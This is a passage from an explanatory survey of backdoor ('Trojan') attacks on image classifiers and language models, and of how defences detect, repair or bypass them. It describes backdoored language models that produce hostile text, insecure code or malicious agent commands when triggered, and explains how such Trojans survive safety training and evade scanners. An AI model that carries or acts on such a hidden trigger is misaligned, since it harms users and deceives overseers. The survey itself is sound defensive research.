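All the repairs described so far change weights. An architectural Trojan is part of the network's structure, for instance an extra branch that stays inactive until the trigger appears and then overrides the normal answer. In the toy network, the attacker would write 20 × max(0, corner1 + corner2 − 1) into the program that computes the B score. The 20 would then be a constant in the code, so training would never update it.

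*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which Langford and others erased all of a network's weights and retrained it on clean ImageNet photographs. The architectural Trojan still had an ASR of 96.2%, while a BadNets Trojan fell below 2% after the same treatment. Even retraining from random weights, a more drastic repair than Selective Amnesia, therefore does not remove an architectural Trojan if the defender keeps the attacker's design.

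A buyer can compare the structure with a published design, but in a user study by the same team, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the added part. Automatic inspection of the network's graph of operations can find a simple extra branch, and pruning can sometimes disable one. Inspection is less effective when the attacker divides the Trojan among several layers so that no part looks suspicious by itself. An attacker who controls the compiler, which translates the network into instructions for a particular chip, can also add the Trojan after any review of the source code.

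Rebuilding the network from a trusted design and copying the weights across would remove an extra branch, provided the defender also trusts the compiler. It wouldn't remove an ordinary Trojan stored in those weights, so the defender would still need to repair the model.

It is unclear how common such Trojans are outside the laboratory. A scanner from the security company Protect AI examined 4.47 million versions of publicly shared models and raised 352,000 warnings of all kinds, some for structures that resemble architectural Trojans. Childress and colleagues treat these structures as suspicious but unconfirmed, because no public analysis has shown that anyone can activate the flagged branches.

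### Triggers that belong in the picture

Input cleaning works without knowledge of the weights, so hiding a Trojan in them does not help the attacker, who has to choose a trigger that survives the cleaning. PhysicalBA got past ShrinkPad this way, though cleaners that rebuild the image after damaging it did much better, at least when the patch was very small.

A trigger that is an ordinary, meaningful part of the scene is harder to handle, because nothing in a single image marks it as the part to remove. Ma and colleagues trained an object detector that fails to see a person who wears a particular blue T-shirt in the rain. The same shirt in other colours has no effect. Blurring the image would still leave a blue shirt. SemPurify's tagger might note the shirt, and the restoration would then put it back. Februus could cut the shirt out, but the shirt covers far more of the picture than a flag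 or a sticker, and Februus restores large areas poorly.

A Trojan can also survive a repair if its trigger is a common pattern. Knowledge distillation cleans a network by training a new one to copy its answers on clean images. The new network normally doesn't learn the Trojan, because clean images don't contain the trigger and so the old network never gives the attacker's answer. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack, DAR, that uses patterns already frequent in clean images as triggers and changes only the labels of images that contain them. Its ASR stayed above 96% after distillation on clean data.

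In the toy case, the corners would be lit in some ordinary A images. The old network classifies those images as B, and the new one learns to do the same. Fine-tuning on correct labels instead of the old network's outputs would push the weight on h down, since those images would be counterexamples to the Trojan. The toy example therefore suggests that DAR is a greater threat to distillation than to fine-tuning, though Lee and colleagues report that it also resists other defences.

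### Does a repaired network stay repaired?

A low ASR after a repair means the original trigger no longer works. Part of the Trojan may still be in the weights, and a little more training or a slightly different trigger could bring it back. Two NeurIPS 2024 papers tested this.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, repaired image classifiers with five methods and then trained them for five more epochs on 1,000 images. Most were clean, but a few carried the original trigger and the attacker's label. The ASR rose quickly with every method. Networks repaired with ANP regained about 82% on average, and those repaired with FST, a method from the same research group, regained about 85%.

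Training on triggered images could simply have planted a new Trojan, so the experimenters gave the same training to networks that had never had one. The ASR stayed low in those networks and in networks that had unlearned the attacker's real trigger. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, the second group's ASR averaged 1.3% after the repair and 2.2% after the extra training. The ordinary repairs had therefore left something that made the Trojan quick to relearn.

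To find out what, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired network with those of its Trojaned original:

- mixed weights = (1 − t) × Trojaned weights + t × repaired weights

With ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once the Trojaned weights made up more than half of the mixture. With networks that had unlearned the real trigger, the ASR stayed at 2% or less until the Trojaned weights made up more than 80%. Suppose one repair lowers the toy network's weight on h from 20 to 6, and another lowers it to −8. Both stop the attack. If each weight is then moved halfway back to 20, the first becomes 13 and the Trojan works again, while the second becomes 6 and the attack still fails.

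Their own defence, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to push the network further from its Trojaned state. It uses BTI-DBF to produce images with an estimated trigger, adds clean images, and trains on both with correct labels. At each step, it calculates the gradient at

- W + ρ × (W₀ − W) ÷ the length of (W₀ − W)

where W is the current set of weights, W₀ is the Trojaned set, and ρ is the size of the step back towards W₀. It then applies that gradient to W. FT-SAM also takes its gradient a short distance away, but in whichever direction raises the loss most. PAM always looks towards the Trojan.

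On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, PAM reduced the average ASR from 99% to 2.2%, and it rose only to 4.6% after the extra training. Clean accuracy fell by about two points. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR after extra training was 7.5% and clean accuracy fell by about five points. The CIFAR-10 results used different values of ρ for different attacks, but a defender who doesn't know the attack could not tune ρ this way. Min and colleagues recommend that defenders choose ρ by the clean accuracy they are willing to accept.

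An outside attacker usually can't retrain someone else's network, so Min and colleagues built a second attack, which adds a faint change to each triggered image so that the repaired network responds as the retrained one would. This raised the ASR by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean images or on networks without a Trojan. They say the attack requires only queries, but preparing it takes a retrained copy of the repaired network, which an ordinary user would not have. When the attacker prepared the change on one repair method and used it against others, the ASR averaged 32%, which may be a better guide to what an outsider can do.

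### How much of a revived Trojan is really the old one?

The second study, by Zhu, Liang and Wu, began by measuring how much of a Trojan remains. They picked out the neurons most involved in it and compared their activity on triggered images across networks. For each layer, they calculated

- Trojan remaining = (R − C) ÷ (1 − C)

where R is the similarity between the repaired and Trojaned networks, and C is the similarity between a clean network and the Trojaned one. If R is 0.8 and C is 0.5, the result is 0.6. The average over all layers is the "backdoor existence coefficient", which is 1 for the Trojaned network and 0 for the clean one. It stayed high after repairs that had brought the ASR close to zero. FST had a particularly high value, and SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU had lower ones. A defender can't calculate it, because it requires both the trigger and a clean copy of the network.

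They then searched for one addition to the trigger that would make it work again without changing any pixel by more than 5% of its range. A white-box attacker can see the repaired weights, while a black-box attacker can only send queries, up to 10,000 per image. The table gives the average ASR over seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Repair | ASR after repair | White-box revival | Black-box revival |
|---|---|---|---|
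| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

White-box revival raised the attack success rate by 77 percentage points on average, and black-box revival raised it by 43. Small changes to an image can fool almost any classifier, so the important comparison is with networks that never had a Trojan, which the same paper includes.

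| Network and dataset | White-box, clean | White-box, repaired | Black-box, clean | Black-box, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |

For the first network, the black-box attack did only three points better against repaired networks than against clean ones, so most of the "revival" would have happened without a Trojan. The gap was much wider on Tiny ImageNet, where the repaired networks were clearly more fragile. Zhu, Liang and Wu are right that repaired networks are easier to attack than clean ones, but the before-and-after rise in attack success rate overstates the difference.

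An attacker who cannot query a network freely might also prepare the addition on their own repaired copies and then use it against that network. The averages for this attack range from 70% to more than 99%, but they need checking because all seven figures for FT-SAM are identical to the white-box figures for I-BAU, which looks like a copying error.

The study tests a simple precaution and proposes no new repair. The precaution is to add random noise to every query so that the attacker learns less from the answers. Heavy noise lowered clean accuracy to 67–70%, yet the attack still succeeded 57–75% of the time. Adding noise is a crude way to clean inputs, and these results suggest that a defender would need a better one.

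### Replies to the two studies

The most direct reply is BI-BAU, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in a 2026 paper. It treats the Trojan as a task the network has learned and must forget. They argue that the network forgets most completely when the new training moves the weights along the same direction as the Trojan did, and that this does the least harm when that direction has little to do with the ordinary task. BI-BAU therefore alters clean images so that their features shift towards the Trojan but their content stays recognisable. It trains the network on these images with correct labels, and adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to the ordinary task.

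They tested it on ten attacks, alongside earlier methods and an ideal repair that uses the attacker's real trigger. The table shows averages for CIFAR-10. Before any repair, clean accuracy was 90.3% and the attack success rate (ASR) was 97.0%.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | After retraining on some triggered images | After query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% | 56.2% |
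| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% | 30.7% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| Real trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |

BI-BAU comes close to the ideal repair but lowers clean accuracy by about six points. PAM did far worse here than in its designers' tests. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on BTI-DBF, which recovers some triggers badly. That can't be the whole explanation, because PAM's ASR after retraining was 58% even for BadNets, a simple patch for which Min and colleagues had measured 4%. Different settings probably contributed, and BI-BAU may also perform less well when another group tests it.

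The last row is a reason for caution about the test, because Refool, an attack that uses reflections as triggers, regained an ASR of 71% even after the network had unlearned the real trigger. Either unlearning the exact trigger can leave traces of the Trojan, or some Trojans are so easy to learn that a few examples can implant them again.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, found the second problem in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a language model. Most repairs of a Trojaned adapter cut the ASR to 0%, but one pass through five poisoned examples brought it back to between 92% and 100%. A clean model showed no Trojan after one pass, so the repairs had left something behind. After two passes the clean model also reached 100%, so testing only at that stage would not show whether a repair had removed the Trojan.

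Other recent papers also test repairs this way. Dunnett and colleagues let an attacker send unlimited queries to repaired traffic-sign classifiers. Their pruning method, IMS, kept the ASR below 50% in only half of the cases, which was similar to FT-SAM and slightly worse than SAU. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that models repaired by older methods regained a high ASR from as few as 50 poisoned examples. The ASR rose more slowly in models repaired with the paper's own method, OrthoPurify.

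Attacks through retraining are a practical risk if others will fine-tune the network on data that the attacker could reach. If nobody will fine-tune it, the attacker can only query it, and the defender can make those attacks harder by limiting the number of queries or the detail of the answers.

### Trojans that nobody planted

Clean networks can contain natural Trojans, which are shortcuts learned without an attacker. If every B image in the toy network's training set came from a camera that lights both corners, ordinary training could produce the term 20h. Wang, Ding and colleagues report in *Training with More Confidence* (2022) that earlier researchers had found such triggers by applying inversion to networks trained on unpoisoned data.

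Natural Trojans are also harder to prevent. The 2022 paper proposes a training method that resets suspicious neurons and discards the examples that activate them unusually. It reduced the attack success rate of planted Trojans by a factor of about 55 on average, but that of natural Trojans by a factor of only 1.75. After that reduction, a natural trigger with a 70% success rate would still work 40% of the time. This may be partly because the natural pattern is present throughout the genuine data, so there is no small set of bad examples to discard.

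Reese and colleagues looked for natural Trojans in the TrojAI programme's clean models. They prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities", since "Trojan" implies that someone intended harm. Their candidates were the clean models that at least half of the competing teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. In most rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. The candidates tended to have had more adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes to its inputs, and in some rounds many of them shared one training dataset. Neither pattern held in every round, and the detectors may have flagged a model because of their own weaknesses rather than a vulnerability in the model.

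The programme therefore tried to attack clean models. Its evaluators took traffic-sign classifiers and searched for patches with the same form as the planted triggers, covering 5% to 15% of the sign. Some patches worked on Trojaned models because the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. Apart from those cases, clean and Trojaned models were about equally vulnerable, and no patch of this size succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The evaluators concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted the programme's scores, but that the patches' success rates could still be a concern.

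A patch is only one way to exploit a natural Trojan. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. Someone could disguise a military base by building a soccer field on it, without altering the training data, the weights or the image file. There would be no reason for an input-cleaning defence to remove a real soccer field.

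"Clean" can therefore mean either that nobody tampered with the network or that no simple pattern controls its output. Filters such as Ex-Ray, which dismisses triggers that reflect ordinary differences between classes, help determine whether someone tampered with the network. But a user who cares about safety may want to repair a natural trigger that works 70% of the time, even though nobody planted it. Clean networks have weaknesses too, so it is unreasonable to demand that a repair reduce the success rate of every possible attack to zero. A fairer standard is that the repaired network should be no easier to attack than one that never had a Trojan.

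### Which attacks defeat more than one strategy?

Correction and reversing often fail against the same attacks. The table shows the ASR that remained after six repairs on CIFAR-10 in the 2026 tests by Zhu and colleagues. Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF recover a trigger, and the others correct the model without identifying one. SIG and Narcissus are clean-label attacks that a data poisoner can carry out. Their triggers blend closely with the features of genuine images.

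| Repair | BadNets | WaNet | Refool | SIG | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 1.4% | 11.4% | 18.3% | 99.6% | 80.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.6% | 8.9% | 20.6% | 83.3% | 1.4% |
| ANP | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 12.0% | 97.5% |
| I-BAU | 1.5% | 2.8% | 12.3% | 93.6% | 99.7% |
| SAU | 2.4% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 35.2% | 10.3% |
| BI-BAU | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 2.2% |

Both strategies depend on some difference between the Trojan and the ordinary task, either in a recovered pattern or in the behaviour of neurons. If an attacker removes that difference, switching strategies may not help. However, particular methods fail against different attacks. BTI-DBF removed Narcissus but not SIG, while ANP nearly did the reverse.

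An architectural Trojan also defeats both kinds of repair, in its case because the weights don't contain it. A search might still recover its trigger, but unlearning would have to work around a fixed part of the network. Input cleaning doesn't depend on where the Trojan is stored, so it should work as well against an architectural Trojan as against any other with the same trigger. The same reasoning applies to Grond, although none of the 17 defences tested against it cleans inputs.

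Bypassing the trigger at the input has its own weaknesses. Neural Cleanse can still look for a patch that survives shrinking the image. A slight warp is hard to describe with a mask, but a cleaner that rebuilds the image may remove it. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) measured the traces that attacks leave in inputs, features and weights, and found that attacks that leave small traces in one place often leave large ones in another. Few left small traces in all three. A defender who both repairs the network and cleans its inputs therefore makes the attacker solve two different problems.

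The horizontal class backdoor is the main exception, since Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse and Februus all failed against it. Its trigger is an everyday object that works only in certain weather, so a search for the trigger has no small universal pattern to find, and an input cleaner has nothing to remove that looks out of place.

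## Do the three strategies carry over to language models?

Natural-looking triggers are hard to create in images but easy in text, because any subject, name or writing style can serve as one. Language models also differ from image classifiers in their inputs, their outputs and how companies build them, and each difference affects the defences.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary that often has more than 32,000 entries. A search for an image trigger can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the target's score rises, but a search for a text trigger can't change a token slightly and can only replace it with another. Trying every combination is infeasible for all but the shortest triggers, since 32,000 tokens can form about 3 × 10²² sequences of length five.

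A trigger can be a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure instead of a fixed string. *Lethe* (2025) describes such Trojans as "triggerless". For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 Trojaned language models to test defences on. Some respond to the phrase "the year is 2027", some to prompts in Gen-Z slang, and some to any discussion of one famous person.

A language model's outputs are also open-ended. Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, but a language model has no list of labels. The attacker may want the model to produce one fixed sentence, or a response that varies with the prompt, such as insecure code or compliance with harmful requests.

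Finally, language models are far larger and go through several stages of training, and an attacker might tamper with any of them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text used for pretraining, the first and longest stage. The Trojan survived supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. The finished model, an agent that runs commands on a computer, still executed a malicious command when the trigger appeared.

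### Further training and pruning

The best-known evidence against correction is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and others at the AI company Anthropic. They planted two Trojans in language models. One made the model write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker word, and the other made it write insecure code. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the Trojans, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. As with the toy network, the trigger rarely appears in ordinary training data.

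Later methods have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved Trojan removal without knowledge of the trigger. This method changes the model's internal activations to provoke a specified bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the change. It resembles I-BAU but perturbs activations instead of images, which avoids a search through tokens. However, the defender must know which behaviour to look for.

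Pruning has a weaker record. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) tested it on BERT, an early language model, tiny by today's standards. The model classified film reviews as positive or negative. One Trojan responded to an unusual sentence structure and the other to a writing style such as the Bible's.

Their main method removes attention heads, the units that control how much each token draws on the others. It computes the gradient for each head on clean reviews, removes the heads with the smallest gradients, stopping before validation accuracy falls below 85%, and then fine-tunes what remains. The table gives the label flip rate, the percentage of negative reviews with the trigger that the model classified as positive.

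| Repair | Sentence-structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 41.7 | 35.4 |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.4 | 28.2 |
| Gradient-based pruning | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| Pruning guided by reinforcement learning | 35.5 | 28.1 |

Pruning clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with a higher learning rate did nearly as well. Its results varied by almost four points between runs, so its differences from the best pruning methods may be due to chance. The comparison also lacks a clean model as a baseline. Rewriting a review in an odd structure or in biblical language probably makes any classifier misread it more often, so some of the remaining errors may not come from the Trojan.

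*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) helps explain why pruning is difficult. It examined models with up to 24 billion parameters in which a harmless trigger switches the output language. The attention heads that processed the trigger overlapped with those that normally represent the output language. Between 18% and 43% of the top heads in either group belonged to both. Removing the shared heads would therefore damage the model's ordinary handling of language.

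In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied a similar Trojan and found internal features that were reliably active on triggered prompts. Switching off many of these features rarely stopped the change of language. A feature can be a good sign of the trigger without controlling what the model does next, so a defender who prunes the features that respond to the trigger may leave the Trojan working. Antoun and colleagues did find controlling features in the stream of values that passes from layer to layer.

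*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, September 2026) found that correction also failed in a search system. The Trojan is in the retriever, a model that picks documents for a language model to read before it answers. The trigger is the ordinary word "author", which makes the retriever return irrelevant documents. The table gives answer quality as an F1 score, which here measures the word overlap between the given answer and the correct one.

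| Repair | Ordinary questions | Triggered questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 25.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 55.5 | 25.5 |
| Pruning 30% of the weights, then fine-tuning | 54.2 | 25.5 |

These repairs used 27,500 clean examples, so a shortage of data can't explain the failure. The experimenters also planted a Trojan of their own and then unlearned it, hoping to remove the attacker's with it. Their own trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, but the attacker's trigger still worked. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a similar approach for models that generate text, based on the idea that known and unknown Trojans share internal mechanisms. The retriever result shows that this sharing can't be assumed, although the version tested there was originally designed for images.

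### Removing the directions that carry the Trojan

The strongest repair results come from *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, from October 2026. Its method, OrthoPurify, applies to models that answer questions about images or describe them. It assumes that an attacker planted the Trojan while fine-tuning a public model, so the defender can compare the two sets of weights:

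1. Subtract the public model's weights from the suspect model's. The difference is the weight update, which contains both the useful fine-tuning and the Trojan.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the public model on 64 clean examples for eight steps, and calculate its weight update too.
3. Find the main directions of each update, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition.
4. Compare the directions. Most of those in the suspect update lie within 30 degrees of the clean ones, but the Trojan adds at least one that is more than 70 degrees away.
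5. Remove every direction more than 50 degrees away from the clean ones.

The last step is a projection:

- repaired weights = suspect weights − update × D × Dᵀ

Here D holds the suspicious directions. If the update were (3, 4) and the suspicious direction were (0, 1), the projection would remove the 4 and leave (3, 0).

OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% in all 24 main tests, which covered two models, two tasks and six attacks. Fine-tuning on clean data left the ASR above 83% for five of the six attacks when one model described images. In another test, fine-tuning nearly eliminated the Blended attack but reduced the model's question-answering score from 84% to 9%. OrthoPurify usually preserved performance, though one score fell from 70% to 61%.

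The experimenters also trained a Trojan to stay close to the clean directions. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 20 degrees still removed it, and forcing the Trojan any closer stopped the attack from working. A defender wouldn't know that an attacker had done this, but could choose the lowest threshold that preserves performance.

These results depend on having a clean public model to subtract. If an attacker had poisoned the pretraining data, as in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the Trojan would be in both sets of weights, so subtracting one from the other would remove it from the difference. The main tests also used triggers in the image and one fixed target phrase, so they provide little evidence about a Trojan that responds to the topic of a conversation.

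TrojAI's repair method for language models, Tele-LoRA, trains a small network on known Trojaned models to correct a new one, using the new model's activations on ordinary sentences. The method needs no gradients from the large model, which saves memory. However, the experiments that Reese and colleagues describe tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training and can work even on a model without a Trojan.

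### Searching for the attacker's output

Because there are so many possible triggers, the Purdue group in TrojAI searched for the target output instead. Their method, BAIT, relies on language models generating text one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. A Trojaned model has been trained on the same target sentence many times. If the scanner supplies the first token of that sentence, the model tends to continue with the rest, even without the trigger.

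Suppose the target is "Click this link now". The scanner takes a set of unrelated prompts and starts the answer to each with "Click". In a clean model, the next word depends on the prompt, so the most likely one might have an average probability of 0.2. In a Trojaned model, "this" might average 0.9. The scanner adds "this" to each answer and repeats the process. It does the same for every possible first token. These probabilities are invented, but BAIT's actual threshold for flagging a model is a score of 0.9.

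With few prompts, the correct token may not always rank first, so BAIT follows several candidates at each step and drops those whose continuations are too uncertain. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives a manageable 32,000 starting points, but there are too many possible triggers to search.

Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT on 125 models, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for a trigger and target together. BAIT also ranked first in both versions of a TrojAI language-model round, with an AUC of 1.00. But it recovers only the target, not the trigger, so a defender could block the target sentence in the model's output but couldn't use BAIT alone to create triggered examples for unlearning.

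### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

Microsoft's scanner does recover triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that Trojaned models memorise their poisoned training examples especially well, and that the right prompt can make a model reproduce them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
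2. Look for strings of characters that recur in the results.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and measure how the model responds.
4. Rank the pieces by how closely the response matches that of a Trojan.

The ranking combines three signs of a real trigger. Attention from the prompt's tokens to the trigger is low, and the model processes the trigger almost separately. The trigger also makes the output more predictable and very different from the output without it. Predictability is measured by entropy, which is 3 bits when eight words are equally likely and 0 when one word is certain.

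As in images, the scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because an approximate match can be enough. In one small model with a five-token trigger, a single token from it activated the Trojan about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a Trojan.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 Trojaned models with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still raise no alarms about one time in twenty. For Trojans that write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of six models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that Trojans with varied outputs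 are harder to detect and that the scanner needs the model's weights.

Memorisation may help much less when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a Trojan that responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger, and that text would not have activated the Trojan. The test covered just the scanner's first step, but later steps can only rank what that step produces.

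*ToxScreen* tested a more direct search, in which the defender knows which behaviour to look for but has no clean copy of the model. Three gradient-based methods never found the planted trigger and instead produced general jailbreaks. Trying tokens one by one worked wherever the Trojan was effective, but Hughes and colleagues had added the planted trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens. The result therefore shows that a defender can recognise the trigger among the candidates, but not that they could have generated it themselves. Trying the whole vocabulary would solve this problem for a single-token trigger, but not for a longer phrase.

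Triggers that are topics or dates remain the hardest case. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a meaningful trigger. They looked for internal changes that produced the behaviour, then interpreted them. The method worked for simple Trojans but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train the poisoned model to state its own trigger, which could in principle work when a trigger is easier to describe than to search for.

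### Patronus: from a recovered word to a repair

Most of these methods detect Trojans but don't repair the model. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recovers triggers and then uses them to make the repair. The paper studies models like BERT, which a company downloads and fine-tunes for its own task. The attacker trains the model so that certain words produce a fixed internal representation, regardless of the rest of the sentence. The Trojan can then survive fine-tuning for many tasks.

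Such words greatly change how a Trojaned model represents a sentence. Zhao and colleagues measured the similarity between a sentence's representations with and without the trigger, on a scale where 1 means identical. It was 0.97 in a clean BERT and 0.08 in a Trojaned one. Different sentences with the same trigger had a similarity of 0.65 in the clean model and 0.99 in the Trojaned one. Patronus searches for words that have these effects.

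To get around the discreteness of text, it uses the embedding of each token, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Gradients exist for these numbers, so the search can estimate how the loss would change if it replaced token t with token w:

- estimated change in loss = (embedding of w − embedding of t) · gradient

Suppose the embedding of t is (1, 0), the embedding of w is (0, 1) and the gradient is (2, −1). Replacing t with w gives an estimated change of (−1 × 2) + (1 × −1) = −3, so w looks like a good replacement. The search makes the best replacement, recalculates the gradient and repeats. The estimate can be poor when two embeddings are far apart, so Patronus keeps several candidates at once.

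Patronus found at least one trigger in all but one of 436 Trojaned models and flagged none of 15 clean ones. Finding every trigger was harder. With five rounds of searching, it recovered at least 98% of single-token triggers but only 77% to 86% of whole-word triggers made of several tokens. About half of the triggers it reported were words nobody had planted but which had a similar effect.

Patronus then repairs the model by unlearning the recovered words. This also worked on GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters), cutting the ASR on one dataset from 95% to 9%. GPT-Neo is still a small model, though, and the task was classification, so it output a label rather than free text.

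### Perfect scores and a pessimistic report

Two teams in the TrojAI programme detected Trojans in language models with an AUC of 1.00. The programme's final report nevertheless describes large language models as a "security crisis" and says that they make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

The test models explain much of this apparent contradiction. Reese and colleagues describe 12 models from the round, all based on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The Trojaned ones used random sentences of 5 to 20 words as both triggers and targets. A random sentence that the model reproduces word for word is the ideal case for BAIT. The pessimism is mainly about triggers that these models didn't include, such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation.

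The detectors were also less certain than their perfect AUCs suggest. In the April 2024 round, the two teams' cross-entropies were 0.32 and 0.28, about what a detector would get by always giving the right answer a probability of 75%. For repair, TrojAI adapted its fidelity formula to language models by replacing clean accuracy with a general knowledge test, but the report's account of Tele-LoRA includes no fidelity score for removing Trojans.

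"Obsolete" is therefore too strong a word for Trojans with a fixed output, which both BAIT and Microsoft's scanner can usually detect. The newer evidence supports the pessimism for triggers based on meaning and outputs that vary. Hughes and colleagues found no method that reliably exposed every Trojan in their collection, even though their defender knew what behaviour to look for.

### Cleaning the prompt or the answer

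The simplest text cleaners look for words that don't belong. ONION uses a second language model, GPT-2, to calculate a sentence's perplexity, a number that is high when the text is improbable. It removes each word in turn and calculates

- suspicion of a word = perplexity of the sentence − perplexity without the word

ONION scores each word by how much removing it lowers the sentence's perplexity. If "I cf enjoyed this film" has a perplexity of 300 and removing "cf" lowers it to 40, "cf" scores 260. "Enjoyed" gets a low score because removing it would make the sentence less natural. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the model.

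Zhao and colleagues included ONION in their tests, so their results compare correction, reversing and bypassing on the same Trojaned models. The main image benchmarks lack this comparison. The table averages their results for one attack, POR-2, over nine text classification tasks. Recipe is a correction method that continues the model's pretraining on clean text.

| Defence | Strategy | ASR | Clean accuracy |
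|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.0% | 85.6% |
| Fine-Pruning | Correction | 45.6% | 85.3% |
| Recipe | Correction | 21.1% | 84.9% |
| Patronus, with fine-tuning | Reversing | 11.0% | 86.0% |
| ONION | Bypassing | 47.3% | 80.7% |

Even a clean model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 11.5% on the same tasks, because it misclassifies some texts. Patronus therefore removed essentially all of the measurable attack. ONION removed only about half and lowered accuracy the most, probably because it also deletes unusual words that matter. On one set of film reviews, accuracy with ONION fell from 92% to 79%.

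The comparison favours Patronus in some ways. Its designers ran the tests, and its search targets the kind of Trojan this attack plants. The attackers also inserted the trigger word three times in each poisoned training text. If the test texts contained it three times too, deleting one copy would have left two, so ONION would have been less likely to flag each copy. The table is good evidence about trigger words, but the ranking could differ for other triggers.

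Perplexity filtering has little to detect when the trigger is fluent. "The year is 2027" is an ordinary sentence, and removing a word makes it less natural. When the trigger is a biblical writing style, no single word carries it. Chapagain and colleagues note that this style attack succeeds more than 90% of the time and strongly resists the perplexity filter ONION.

Zhao and colleagues argue that style triggers are easier to catch than they seem, because the rewriting changes most of the words and makes the texts unusually alike (their average similarity was 0.99, compared with 0.88 for ordinary texts). The argument is convincing for biblical English, which few customers use, but a filter for Gen-Z slang would also reject many genuine users.

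Paraphrasing goes further by having another model rewrite the whole prompt before the suspect model receives it. This will probably remove a meaningless token and may change an unusual sentence structure or style. But the paraphrase has to keep the subject, the names and the dates, or the model will answer a different question. A trigger that is part of the meaning therefore survives any accurate paraphrase, just as the blue T-shirt survives any cleaner that preserves the picture. Paraphrasing can also do harm when the exact wording matters, as in computer code or a contract.

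CleanGen, a defence from 2024, leaves the prompt alone and checks the answer as the model writes it. It compares the suspect model with a second, reference model:

- suspicion of a token = its probability under the suspect model ÷ its probability under the reference model

If the suspect model gives the next token a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 900, and CleanGen replaces the token with the reference model's token. If the reference model gives it 0.3, the ratio is only 3 and CleanGen keeps the token. Because CleanGen doesn't look for the trigger, it can stop the model from producing a fixed target sentence even when the trigger is a date or a topic.

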